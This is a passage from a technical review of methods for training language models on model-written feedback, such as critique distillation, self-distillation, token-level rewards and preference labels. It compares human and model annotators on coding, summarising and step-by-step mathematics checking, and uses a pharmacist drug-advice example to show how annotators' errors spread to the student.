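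Discarding failed revisions also wastes information. Song and colleagues train the student on its own revised answers too, but they weight each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were correct, the average is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so training makes the wrong one less likely. This method worked better than training only on the correct revisions and raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves to 80.2 percent. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results.

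### Critiques as context

A model often answers better with a critique in its prompt, but users don't supply one. Training a model to revise its answers doesn't reliably improve its first attempts. Song and colleagues rewarded a student for both its first attempt and its revision. Its first attempts on Knights and Knaves scored 35.2 percent, no better than the 37.3 percent after ordinary training, though its first attempts on one other puzzle improved greatly. Two newer methods put the critique in the model's context during training and aim to keep the benefit when the critique is removed.

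In critique-guided distillation, the student writes a first answer, and the annotator writes a critique and then a refined answer. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues fine-tune the student to produce the refined answer from the question, its first answer and the critique. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the annotator, Llama 3.1 8B as the student and 100,000 questions from the web. After training, the student answers in one pass without a critique.

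The most informative comparison is with a student trained to produce the same kind of refined answers but given only the questions as input. Critique-guided distillation averaged 46.9 percent on the five mathematics tests, compared with 43.7 percent for that student. On three tests of general reasoning, the averages were 36.7 and 31.9 percent. Critique-guided distillation also avoided the damage to instruction-following, scoring 76.1 on IFEval.

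The mathematics result is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the 3.2-point lead comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, on which the new method solved four more. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also give an incorrect proof that adding a critique brings the student's distribution closer to the correct answers. The proof relies on Jensen's inequality, which gives the opposite ordering. A false critique could move the student further from the correct answers.

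Self-distillation deals more directly with the missing critique. The student answers a question, and an annotator criticises the answer. A second copy of the student then gets the question and the critique. This informed copy writes nothing. It goes through the student's answer and computes how probable each token would be for a model that had read the critique. The difference shows which tokens the critique supports:

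A = log P(token | question, critique, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the informed copy gives it 0.05, A is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the informed copy gives it 0.8 instead, A is +0.47 and training makes it more likely. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a company's account of its own research, gives the example of a program with a single equals sign where Python needs two. When the critique points out the error, the large values of A cluster around that line. In practice, training compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible token at each position, so the student also learns what it should have written.

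The method needs only the text of the critique, not the token probabilities that soft preference labels require. A developer can therefore use a commercial annotator that doesn't reveal those probabilities.

The form of the critique matters a great deal. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. The annotator, QwQ-32B, had the reference solution in its prompt. It copied the student's correct steps almost word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued to the answer in the student's style. Kara and Ersoy compared showing the informed copy these step-aligned critiques with showing it the reference solution, and with reinforcement learning on correctness alone.

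| Training signal | Correct attempts (%) | Problems where the most common answer was correct (%) | Problems solved at least once in 12 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 19.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Reference solution as context | 30.6 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Step-aligned critique as context | 35.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 |

The likely reason is that a reference solution differs from the student's work in wording and approach even where the student is right. The reference solution therefore lowered the probability of tokens throughout the student's answer, including those in correct steps. The step-aligned critiques lowered it mainly at the error.

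The test had only 30 problems, so the lead of 5.3 points in correct attempts is 19 attempts out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result from any point in training, which inflates all three rows. Robert and Qader (2026) note in their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that Qwen models can improve on such tests even when the training signal is random. Kara and Ersoy's result needs repeating on another family of models before a developer relies on it.

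Kara and Ersoy's plots of individual answers also show a problem for anyone writing an annotator's prompt. When the critique quoted the wrong step in full and then corrected it, the informed copy tended to repeat the error, and the signal favoured the mistake. When the critique confirmed that a step was correct without repeating it, the signal often went against the correct wording. Experts naturally quote what they object to, so comments that are clear to a person may need rewriting before they can serve as context here.

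Another risk comes from showing the informed copy the solution. It then has less need to hesitate or try alternatives, and the student may learn to skip those steps too. Robert and Qader cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised the success rate of single attempts from 71.9 to 73.4 percent but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. This suggests that the model had lost some less common but correct approaches.

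They argue that hints and error feedback are safer than complete answers. In one comparison they describe, a stronger model taught a weaker one, and the score on a Chinese exam benchmark was 71.3 when the teacher received step-by-step hints, 63.0 when it received no extra information, and 59.5 when it received the final answer. Kara and Ersoy's critiques usually end with the final answer, so they may carry some of this risk despite their good alignment.

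*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested feedback from a critic that was told not to write a full solution or state the final answer. The critic was either GPT-5 mini or the student itself. At the best training settings, the student's own feedback could improve performance on new tasks as much as the best ordinary fine-tuning did, with no loss of earlier abilities.

### Feedback tied to particular words

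An annotator can also mark the passages its feedback refers to. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) had GPT-4o reason about an answer, write a critique and list the answer's good and poor phrases. It then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce the same critiques and lists, and used this model as the reward model. Each token in the student's answer gets a reward of +1 if it is in a good phrase, −1 if it is in a poor phrase and 0 otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then uses these rewards to adjust the student.

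This made training more precise than giving each answer a single score. On four sets of programming problems, the student's average pass rate was 66.1 percent, compared with 62.5 for PPO with a single score and 62.3 for imitation learning from language feedback. In a comparison of answers to general questions, the student scored 34.7, compared with 32.4 for PPO and 30.1 for imitation learning.

The written reasoning was essential. When GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining why, this training lowered the model's programming average from 61.1 to 59.2 percent. Labelling too much of the text also hurt results. On summaries, a version that labelled about 70 percent of the tokens did much worse than one that labelled about 30 percent, because many of the extra labels fell on words with little bearing on quality.

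The reward model reproduces GPT-4o's marks only roughly. For code, GPT-4o had also marked 84 percent of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found 71 percent of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. For general questions the figures were 46 and 22 percent, so more than half of the reward model's penalties fell on tokens that GPT-4o hadn't marked. Wang and colleagues argue that missed faults matter less than false penalties, since a missed fault only leaves the student without a signal. That is reasonable, but false penalties were also common on general questions.

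Omissions are harder to handle, because a missing sentence has no tokens to mark. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is the fault described. The pharmacist's complaint about the missing alcohol warning would have the same problem.

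### What each method keeps and which errors get through

| Method | What reaches the student | What is lost | Annotation errors that do the most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | One number per answer | The reason for the judgement and the location of the fault | A consistent preference for something irrelevant |
| Critique as target | The full critique, if the student is the critic | Any direct demonstration of a better answer | Invented faults and empty comments |
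| Refinement | A corrected answer | The critique and the failed draft | False corrections that the filter can't detect |
| Critique as context | A change in the probability of each token, or a refined answer learned with the critique in view | Points the model can't act on | False critiques, and in self-distillation true ones that quote the error |
| Marked phrases | +1, 0 or −1 for each token | Omissions and the severity of a fault | Marks on the wrong words |

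None of these studies compares all five methods on the same annotations, and each newer method's best results come from the researchers who proposed it, so the published results don't support a general ranking. The kind of error a developer can detect is a better basis for choosing a method.

Suppose a draft correctly says to take a medicine "with or without food", and the annotator wrongly says it should tell patients to take it with food. In a preference label, this mistake slightly lowers the draft's rating compared with the other draft, and if such mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out over thousands of labels. A refinement would add the false instruction to the student's training text. With marked phrases, the student would lose reward for the correct words, and self-distillation would probably make those words less likely too.

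The more detailed methods therefore pass on more of the expert's judgement and more of the annotator's mistakes, but they also make individual mistakes easier to find. A pharmacist who reads the critique or the refinement can spot the false instruction and remove it, but can't tell from a label of 0.7 that anything is wrong.

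## How feedback from a model compares with feedback from people

A model's mistakes in feedback matter less if people would have made just as many. The fairest way to compare the two sources is to train one student model on human feedback and another on model feedback. When researchers did this, human feedback was clearly better for repairing programs, the two sources tied on summarising short posts, and which was better for checking mathematics depended on the test.

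### Critiques of faulty programs

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using models from 2022. The student model was CodeGen-Mono, which writes Python and has 6.1 billion weights. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 exercises for entry-level programmers.

For the human version, the researchers chose exercises that the student had failed in all 30 attempts, then applied their imitation-learning method. Hired workers wrote the critiques, and a second copy of CodeGen, fine-tuned on 44 human repairs, produced the rewrites. The student trained on 78 rewrites that passed their tests. For the model version, OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the rewrites, with one or two examples in its prompt.

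In the results below, pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass every test, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts does.

| What the student trained on | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26 | 59 |
| Rewrites that followed human critiques | 36 | 68 |
| Repairs written by people | 33 | 68 |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| InstructGPT's critiques and rewrites, one exemplar | 19 | 55 |
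| InstructGPT's critiques and rewrites, two exemplars | 25 | 59 |

Human critiques raised pass@1 by 10 points, while InstructGPT's critiques left it at 25 percent at best, about where it started. The test had only 100 exercises, so each figure could be off by several points, but the 11-point lead of human critiques over InstructGPT's on the same exercises is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3-point lead of human critiques over human repairs could well be due to chance. Even so, a developer who has paid for critiques seems to gain little by also paying people to repair every program, beyond the few dozen repairs that taught the second copy of CodeGen to follow critiques.

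The model version failed even though every rewrite in its training data had passed the tests. MBPP's own solutions are also correct, and training on them lowered pass@1 to 22 percent, so correctness alone doesn't explain which training sets are useful. Chen and colleagues computed the probability that the untrained student assigned to each program and found more low-probability programs among MBPP's solutions than among the human repairs or the second copy's rewrites. They suggest that a student learns more easily from programs that resemble its own.

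This complicates the comparison between people and InstructGPT. In the human version, a copy of the student wrote the repairs, so they were probably in the student's own style. InstructGPT's repairs lacked that advantage, so part of the 11-point gap may come from who wrote the repairs rather than from the quality of the critiques. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving both sets of critiques to the same rewriting model, but they didn't.

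InstructGPT criticised and repaired programs for 50, 100 and 200 exercises, as a test of whether more model feedback would help. Pass rates rose modestly but stayed below those of the student trained through human feedback, which used only 122 critiques.

The critiques also differed in content and length. Chen and colleagues read 50 from each source and found that the human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. Across the full dataset, the human critiques averaged 69 words and InstructGPT's averaged 24. Every program had failed its tests, but 14 percent of InstructGPT's critiques identified no problem to fix and another 8 percent were unrelated to the program, while none of the human critiques had either fault.

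However, the researchers had first discarded human critiques they judged incorrect and those whose repair failed the tests or changed too much of the program. They did not filter InstructGPT's critiques this way, so the inspection compares vetted human feedback with unvetted model feedback. Vetting the model's critiques would remove many of the empty and irrelevant ones, but it would require someone to read them.

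Chen et al. expected the gap between model and human feedback to narrow as models improved, and it has partly done so. Song et al. and Kapusuzoglu et al. used annotator models from 2024 or later and got large gains from their critiques, whereas InstructGPT's critiques had produced none. But both groups compared their methods with other ways of training on model feedback or rewards, so their results don't show whether a modern annotator model would match Chen et al.'s hired workers.

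### Preferences between short texts

Lee and colleagues compared human and model preference labels using Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023. The student was the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the annotator was the largest. They trained one reward model on human preferences from existing datasets and another on the annotator's preferences for the same data. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the student by reinforcement learning. Human raters ranked the outputs, with three raters for each item. The baseline in this table is the student before reinforcement learning.

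| Share of comparisons won | Summaries (%) | Summaries, adjusted for length (%) | Helpful replies (%) | Helpful replies, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model feedback against baseline | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human feedback against baseline | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| Model feedback against human feedback | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

The adjustment for length matters because both kinds of training made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to just over 160, and raters often prefer longer texts. Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted which of two texts raters would prefer from the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the result for texts of equal length. The adjustment removed more than half of the apparent gain on summaries for both human and model feedback, and the two remained tied.

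For harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately, since many pairs of replies were equally safe. They rated 88 percent of replies harmless after training on model feedback, 76 percent after training on human feedback and 64 percent at baseline. The difference between model and human feedback was statistically significant, and it grew by a point after the adjustment for length.

These ties and wins are surprising because the reward models trained on human labels were more accurate. They picked the better summary in 79.3 percent of the preferences held out from training, compared with 74.2 percent for reward models trained on the annotator's labels. The figures were 76.0 and 67.8 percent for helpfulness, and 72.1 and 69.7 percent for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues point out that the held-out preferences came from the same source as the human training labels, so this test favors the reward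 models trained on those labels.

Another of their experiments suggests that reward model accuracy is a poor guide to how well the student writes. They trained two students on labels from the same annotator, which used the short preamble for one and detailed instructions and reasoning for the other. The short preamble produced the more accurate reward model, 77.9 percent against 74.2, but raters preferred that student's summaries only 41 percent of the time. A developer choosing between two sources of labels should train a small student on each and ask people which writes better.

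Direct scoring, which leaves out the reward model, also helped. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the annotator, its summaries beat the baseline's 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when the same annotator's labels trained a reward model. Direct scoring won 60 percent of comparisons between the two methods, or 56 percent after adjusting for length. It also worked on helpful replies, winning 66 percent of comparisons with the baseline, although the annotator there was the same model that the student started from.

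Combining human and model labels brought no benefit. A reward model trained on both led to summaries that beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for human labels alone in the same experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest starting with cheap model labels and then collecting human preferences on the improved student's outputs, but they didn't try it.

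The tie came on a task that required no expertise from the human labellers or the final raters, because any careful reader can judge whether a summary of a Reddit post is good. The human-feedback student also depended partly on model judgement, because the researchers used a language model to help choose which saved version of each student to evaluate. Lee and colleagues say that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. Their results give no reason to expect an annotator to match the pharmacist on drug interactions.

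### Checking mathematics step by step

Some judgements are harder than choosing between two summaries, such as scoring each step of a mathematical solution rather than the whole. To build reward models that do this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained versions of the same 7-billion-weight model on labels from three sources, as described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

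The human labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people marked the steps of solutions to competition problems. The model labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step in 860,000 other solutions. A cheaper method labelled the same 860,000 solutions by having a model continue from each step eight times and counting the step as correct if any continuation reached the known final answer.

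| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (average F1) | Choosing the best of eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Finding errors and choosing solutions test different things. Human labels gave the best results at finding errors, by 10 points and with less than a third of the data, but the worst results at choosing solutions.

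In ProcessBench, the error-finding test, the reward model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones and is low if either is low, so a reward model can't score well by approving everything. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the reward model trained on Qwen's labels passed 95.4 percent of sound solutions but located the error in only 22.3 percent of flawed ones, for an F1 of 36.1. With human labels, the figures were 86.3 and 29.8 percent, for an F1 of 44.3. Human labels helped on olympiad problems even though PRM800K doesn't include any. Labels from sampled continuations did best only on grade-school problems.

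In the best-of-eight test, a model writes eight solutions to each problem and the reward model chooses one, which is scored only on its final answer. But a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that this happens more often on harder problems. A reward model that correctly marks such a solution down may choose another with a wrong answer and get no credit for that problem.

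Labels from sampled continuations have the same weakness. If a solution has an error in its third step but a continuation still reaches the right answer, the faulty step gets a "correct" label. These labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, which is close to what the best-of-eight test rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The model trained on human labels located the error 38.2 percent of the time, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset built from sampled continuations, located it 3.8 percent of the time.

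The best-of-eight results are also too close together for their order to mean much. All three reward models did worse than taking the most common of the eight final answers, which was right 66.2 percent of the time. A developer who used only this test would have concluded that the human labels were not worth paying for.

To improve the labels from sampled continuations, Zhang and colleagues used a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the continuations placed the error at the same point. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions survived. The reward model trained on these found errors about as well as the one trained on all of Qwen's labels, and much better than the one trained on all the continuation labels. The filter probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons. Qwen misses mistakes that it can't recognise, while continuations miss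 mistakes that a later step can repair, so the two methods rarely mark the same wrong point.

Their final 7-billion-weight reward model, trained on labels filtered in this way, reached an F1 of 73.5, which is 17 points above the version trained on human labels. It also beat the annotator, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. Without the filter, a reward model trained on the annotator's labels had scored 15 points below the annotator.

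Within one study, model labels went from doing worse than human labels to doing better. The final comparison was uneven, because the researchers refined the model labels at length but used the human labels unchanged. The continuations also depended on about 500,000 problems with known answers, and a hospital has no such answer key for its patients' questions. It could still compare the annotator with another check that makes different mistakes, such as a search of the official product information.

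Better annotators have since narrowed the gap further. When Zhang and colleagues prompted o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, it scored 87.9 on the error-finding test, compared with 61.2 for the annotator they had used.

### How capable the annotator must be

Larger models agree with people more often when labeling preferences. In Lee and colleagues' study of summaries, where guessing would give 50 percent agreement, the large PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78.0 percent of the time, the small one 73.8 percent and the extra-small one 62.7 percent.

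The students differed much less than these figures suggest. Raters preferred the student trained on the extra-small model's labels to the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the student trained on the large model's. The difference could be chance, and after the adjustment for length both came to 59 percent. The extra-small annotator was the same size as the student, so for this task the annotator did not need to be the stronger model. Its random errors apparently still cancelled out at an agreement rate of 62.7 percent. This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment on preambles, where the students clearly differed even though agreement differed by only 2 points, so agreement alone doesn't predict how well a student will turn out.

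Mistakes matter more in critiques, because a reader may act on a single bad one. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) attached a model-written critique to each response in 5,000 pairs that people had already labelled, then trained reward models to read the response and critique together. This table shows how accurately reward models built on three different starting models preferred correct code or mathematics to a faulty version.

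| Annotator that wrote the critiques | Llama 2 7B (%) | Command 35B, base version (%) | Command R 35B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 71.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
| Command R+ (103B) | 69.9 | 81.4 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0 | 85.3 | 87.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the weakest reward model's score by 20 points, while those from the 7-billion-weight annotator lowered it by 11. Command R did best with no critiques. It had already trained on a large amount of preference data, and Ye and colleagues think this left less for the critiques to add. That would explain why the critiques didn't help, but not why they lowered its score by 16 or 17 points. Perhaps the reward model learned to rely on critiques that were less accurate than its own scoring.

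Averaged over four kinds of task, 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques produced a better reward model than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With Command R+ as the annotator, 5,000 pairs with critiques were about as effective as 90,000 without. On ordinary chat, however, nearly all the reward models trained on 5,000 pairs chose the better reply less than half the time, with or without critiques. Ye and colleagues did not use the reward models to train a student.

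Newer models write much better feedback, but their ability on the task still limits its quality. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, had GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-5 mini criticise each other's answers over repeated attempts at the same problem. They didn't update any weights, so the experiment measures how much the feedback helps immediately, not its value as training data. For comparison, they told each model only whether its answer was right, which requires an answer key.

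On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the critiques did as well as the answer key. GPT-5 mini's best score was 94.4 percent with critiques from GPT-5 and 93.0 percent with the key. GPT-5's best score was 93.3 percent with critiques from GPT-5 mini and 92.2 percent with the key. Each difference is about one answer in 90. On the harder OmniMath problems, GPT-5 reached 82.8 percent with the key but 74.5 percent with critiques from GPT-5 mini, which could solve 62.5 percent of the problems unaided. Tu and colleagues conclude that critiques can replace a known answer only if the critic is good enough at the task.

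The AIME result is weaker evidence than the OmniMath result of how much a good critique helps, because GPT-5 mini did almost as well on AIME without informative feedback. It scored 93.3 percent with its own critiques and 91.7 percent when the researchers told it every time that its answer was wrong. The older o4-mini depended more on the content of the feedback, and its score fell from 91.1 to 83.3 percent in the same test.

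Other work has found uses for critics weaker than the model they criticise. In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues tested models of different strengths as writer, critic and reviser of code. Feedback from weaker critics was sometimes as effective as feedback from stronger ones.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a critic can help without solving the problem, by pointing out a missing condition or an unchecked case and leaving the stronger model to work out the rest. They had a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4 criticise answers from the 14-billion-parameter version. After revision, the larger model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent.

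Much of the IFEval gain may come from the second attempt itself. Jin and colleagues tested revision with a bad critique, though not with no critique at all. They looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and attached it to all of the model's answers to the same task. With 16 attempts per task, the share of IFEval tasks with at least one success was 77.8 percent without revision, 88.0 percent with the bad critique and 90.8 percent when each answer had its own critique, so the bad critique still produced most of the gain. On GPQA Diamond the figures were 83.8, 83.3 and 90.4 percent, so nearly all of the gain there depended on the content of the critique.

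Jin and colleagues also trained stronger models on weak critiques, using a form of self-distillation. The larger Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. In a separate run, Qwen3-4B learned from the critiques of a 1.7-billion-weight model, and its score on 121 science questions rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the end of the run. They kept only critiques after which the model's revised answer was correct, so the hardest part of the judging relied on an answer key or an automatic check. Their results show that stronger models can learn something useful from weak critiques, but a developer without such a check couldn't filter the critiques in the same way.

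Weak annotators helped here but did harm in Ye and colleagues' experiment. The difference seems to be how well the model reading a bad critique can ignore it. A strong model revising its own answer can do so, but a small reward model that has learned to base its score on the critique is less able to.

### Students too small to use the feedback

Even good feedback doesn't help a model that can't act on it. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions that required comparing two companies' financial reports, then let them revise their answers after feedback. GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale from 3 to 15. Feedback from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 improved the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but not those of a 1-billion-parameter one, which had scored only 4.5 before feedback.

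Neither small model could improve through its own feedback. The 3-billion-weight model's score fell from 7.5 to 6.7, and the smaller one's from 4.5 to 3.8. Even GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 13.7 to 13.5. But after revision, the models' calculation code ran without errors more often, probably because the feedback included the results of running it.

A feedback model's subject knowledge could matter more than its size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved with feedback from Fino1-8B, a model of the same size and design that other researchers had fine-tuned on financial data. By contrast, when Tu and colleagues ran a test that required facts from a document collection, most models did worse when they reviewed their own answers than when they had no feedback. An annotator that lacks information about a drug interaction can't include it in feedback to the student, however well the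 exemplars show the pharmacist's style.

Tu and colleagues also report that stronger models gain more from feedback. They measured the share of a model's initial failures that repeated attempts with feedback fixed, and this share rose with the model's initial score. The correlation was strong on two coding tests, at 0.97 and 0.83, but weak on AIME and OmniMath, at 0.33 and 0.24. Each model in this comparison reviewed its own work, so the stronger models had better feedback as well as more ability to use it, and the correlations can't separate these two effects.

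A small model can learn to use critiques better. After fine-tuning on the 44 human repairs, Chen and colleagues' CodeGen could repair 47 percent of failed programs within ten attempts, up from 13.8 percent. It still struggled with long critiques and succeeded less often when a critique covered more bugs, so it couldn't take full advantage of the more thorough human critiques. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such critiques up and having the model fix one bug at a time.

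The hospital's developer can test whether the student can use critiques by having it revise the 20 drafts with and without the pharmacist's comments, then asking the pharmacist to compare the revisions without knowing which is which. If the comments make no difference, a better annotator won't help as long as the student has to interpret the critiques itself. The developer can instead have a larger model write the refinements, or train the student on preference labels, since neither requires the student to understand a critique.

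## Wrong, empty and invented feedback

An annotator's comment can be fluent, follow the exemplars' format and still be wrong. Suppose a patient taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol asks whether she can also take paracetamol tablets for a headache. The student's draft reads: "Yes. Take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day." That is the normal adult dose, but combined with the cold remedy it could put her over the daily limit. A pharmacist would notice this at once, but an annotator could get the feedback wrong in at least six ways.

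| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise for faulty work | "Accurate and clear. No changes needed." |
| Invented flaw | "The dose is too high. Adults should take only one tablet at a time." |
| Real flaw, wrong explanation | "She shouldn't take both, because paracetamol stops cold remedies from working." |
| Restating the task | "The answer should tell the patient whether she can take the tablets with her cold remedy." |
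| Advice that makes the output worse | "Suggest taking both at once, so that the headache clears faster." |
| Score that contradicts the text | "This would lead her to take a double dose of paracetamol. Score: 9 out of 10." |

The damage depends on how the developer uses the feedback. Praise for a dangerous draft rewards the student for writing it. A restatement does no direct harm, but whoever revises the draft has to find the fault without help. Bad advice does the most damage when it is used to refine the draft, because the student then trains on text that follows the advice.

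A wrong explanation is harder to notice because the corrected draft can still be right. The draft may correctly tell a patient not to take paracetamol with a cold remedy, even if the feedback gives a false reason. But a student that learns the false reason may also forbid paracetamol with cold remedies that contain no paracetamol. When a comment's score contradicts its text, a critic trained on the text can learn that the draft is dangerous, while a reward model trained on the score learns that it is excellent.

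### Grading a critique claim by claim

A single mark for a whole critique doesn't show which of these errors it contains. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, proposed a finer method called MetaCritique. It splits a critique into the smallest claims that make sense on their own and then computes two figures:

precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

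recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all claims in the reference critique

The reference is an ideal critique of the same output. Precision falls when the annotator invents flaws, and recall falls when it misses real ones. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the pharmacist's comment on the paracetamol draft is the reference and makes four claims: the remedy already contains paracetamol, the two together could exceed the daily limit, the answer should advise against taking both, and it should say what to do if she has already taken both. The annotator writes that the draft answers the question directly, that the remedy contains paracetamol, and that the tablet dose is too high. Two of the annotator's three claims are true, so precision is 0.67. They cover one of the pharmacist's four, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is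 0.36.

The remark about directness was true but useless, yet it raised precision. An annotator could get perfect precision by restating the task and never mentioning a fault, so neither figure is safe to use alone. Both figures also leave out the numerical score. Advice is hard to grade because a suggestion can be harmful without being false.

Experts rarely have time to write references for hundreds of outputs, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, do every step. It wrote a reference answer and a reference critique, split the critiques into claims and judged each claim. GPT-4's judgements matched postgraduate students' labels on 85 to 89 percent of claims, compared with 85 to 90 percent for another student who judged a sample of 100 claims.

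GPT-4 judged the truth of claims in model-written critiques more accurately when it wrote a reference answer beforehand (88.0 percent) than when it worked out its answer and judged the claim in a single step (81.5 percent). This suggests that an annotator should answer the patient's question itself before it reviews the draft.

Sun and colleagues also compared scores for whole critiques with scores computed from the students' labels. MetaCritique's F1 correlated with the label-based scores at 0.84 on human-written critiques and 0.89 on model-written ones. When GPT-4 gave each critique a mark from 1 to 7 instead, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. The comparison is biased towards MetaCritique, because the students labelled claims that GPT-4 had extracted and checked them against GPT-4's references, and the same formula turned their labels into scores. It shows that GPT-4 can apply the method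 about as well as a student, but neither would detect a fault that GPT-4 missed in its own reference.

Sun and colleagues warn that recall works poorly for creative writing, where many different suggestions can be good and no reference can list them all.

### How accurate critiques are

Sun and colleagues used MetaCritique to score critiques written by people and by four models from 2023. Three of these models, SelFee, UltraCM and AUTO-J, are open models with 13 billion parameters that were trained to write critiques.

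| Who wrote the critique | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| AUTO-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

By this measure, about a quarter of the claims in the open models' critiques were false, and people made false claims too. People rank fourth on F1, but their score reflects the length of their critiques as much as their insight. Their critiques contained 3.3 claims on average, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's references, so they lost recall for every minor point they left out. An expert who named only the one dangerous fault would score badly. Developers who adopt the method should use the expert's own comments as the reference where they can, and weight the claims by importance.

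The scores partly reflect how useful a critique is. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers by following each of two critiques, and both human and model evaluators tended to prefer the revision that followed the critique with the higher F1.

*Digital Socrates*, which trained small critics on GPT-4's critiques, reports more favourable results. Gu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate critiques of models' explanations of their answers to science and common-sense questions. The workers rated 92 percent of GPT-4's critiques good, compared with 82 percent for a critic with 13 billion weights, trained mostly on such critiques, and 75 percent for one with 7 billion. GPT-4's choice of the main type of flaw overlapped with the workers' in 81 percent of cases, and its score for the explanation was within one point of theirs, on a scale from 0 to 5, in 88 percent.

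The test was easy because the questions were multiple-choice, many at grade-school level, and the critic received the correct answer. "Good" also included critiques that the workers thought mostly helpful but open to improvement. The 92 percent can't be carried over to expert work, because crowdworkers can check a claim about paper clips but could easily approve a confident, false claim about a drug interaction.

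In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, with exemplars in the prompt for each step. They examined 35 cases in which revision had failed to improve a program or a mathematical solution. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of these cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. In the remaining 6 percent, the feedback was good but the model applied it badly.

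They also read 35 successful revisions and found that in a third of them, the model had corrected the answer even though the feedback was partly wrong. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was right, as Chen and colleagues also found with programs.

False praise was the main problem in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was some version of "everything looks good" on 94 percent of the problems, although it had solved only 74.8 percent of them. Even if every answer it criticized was wrong, it approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues think a chain of reasoning that looks consistent can mislead the model, since the mistake may be a single operation in one line.

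They also measured how much harm empty feedback does, by replacing specific comments such as "avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" with generic ones such as "improve the efficiency of the code".

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

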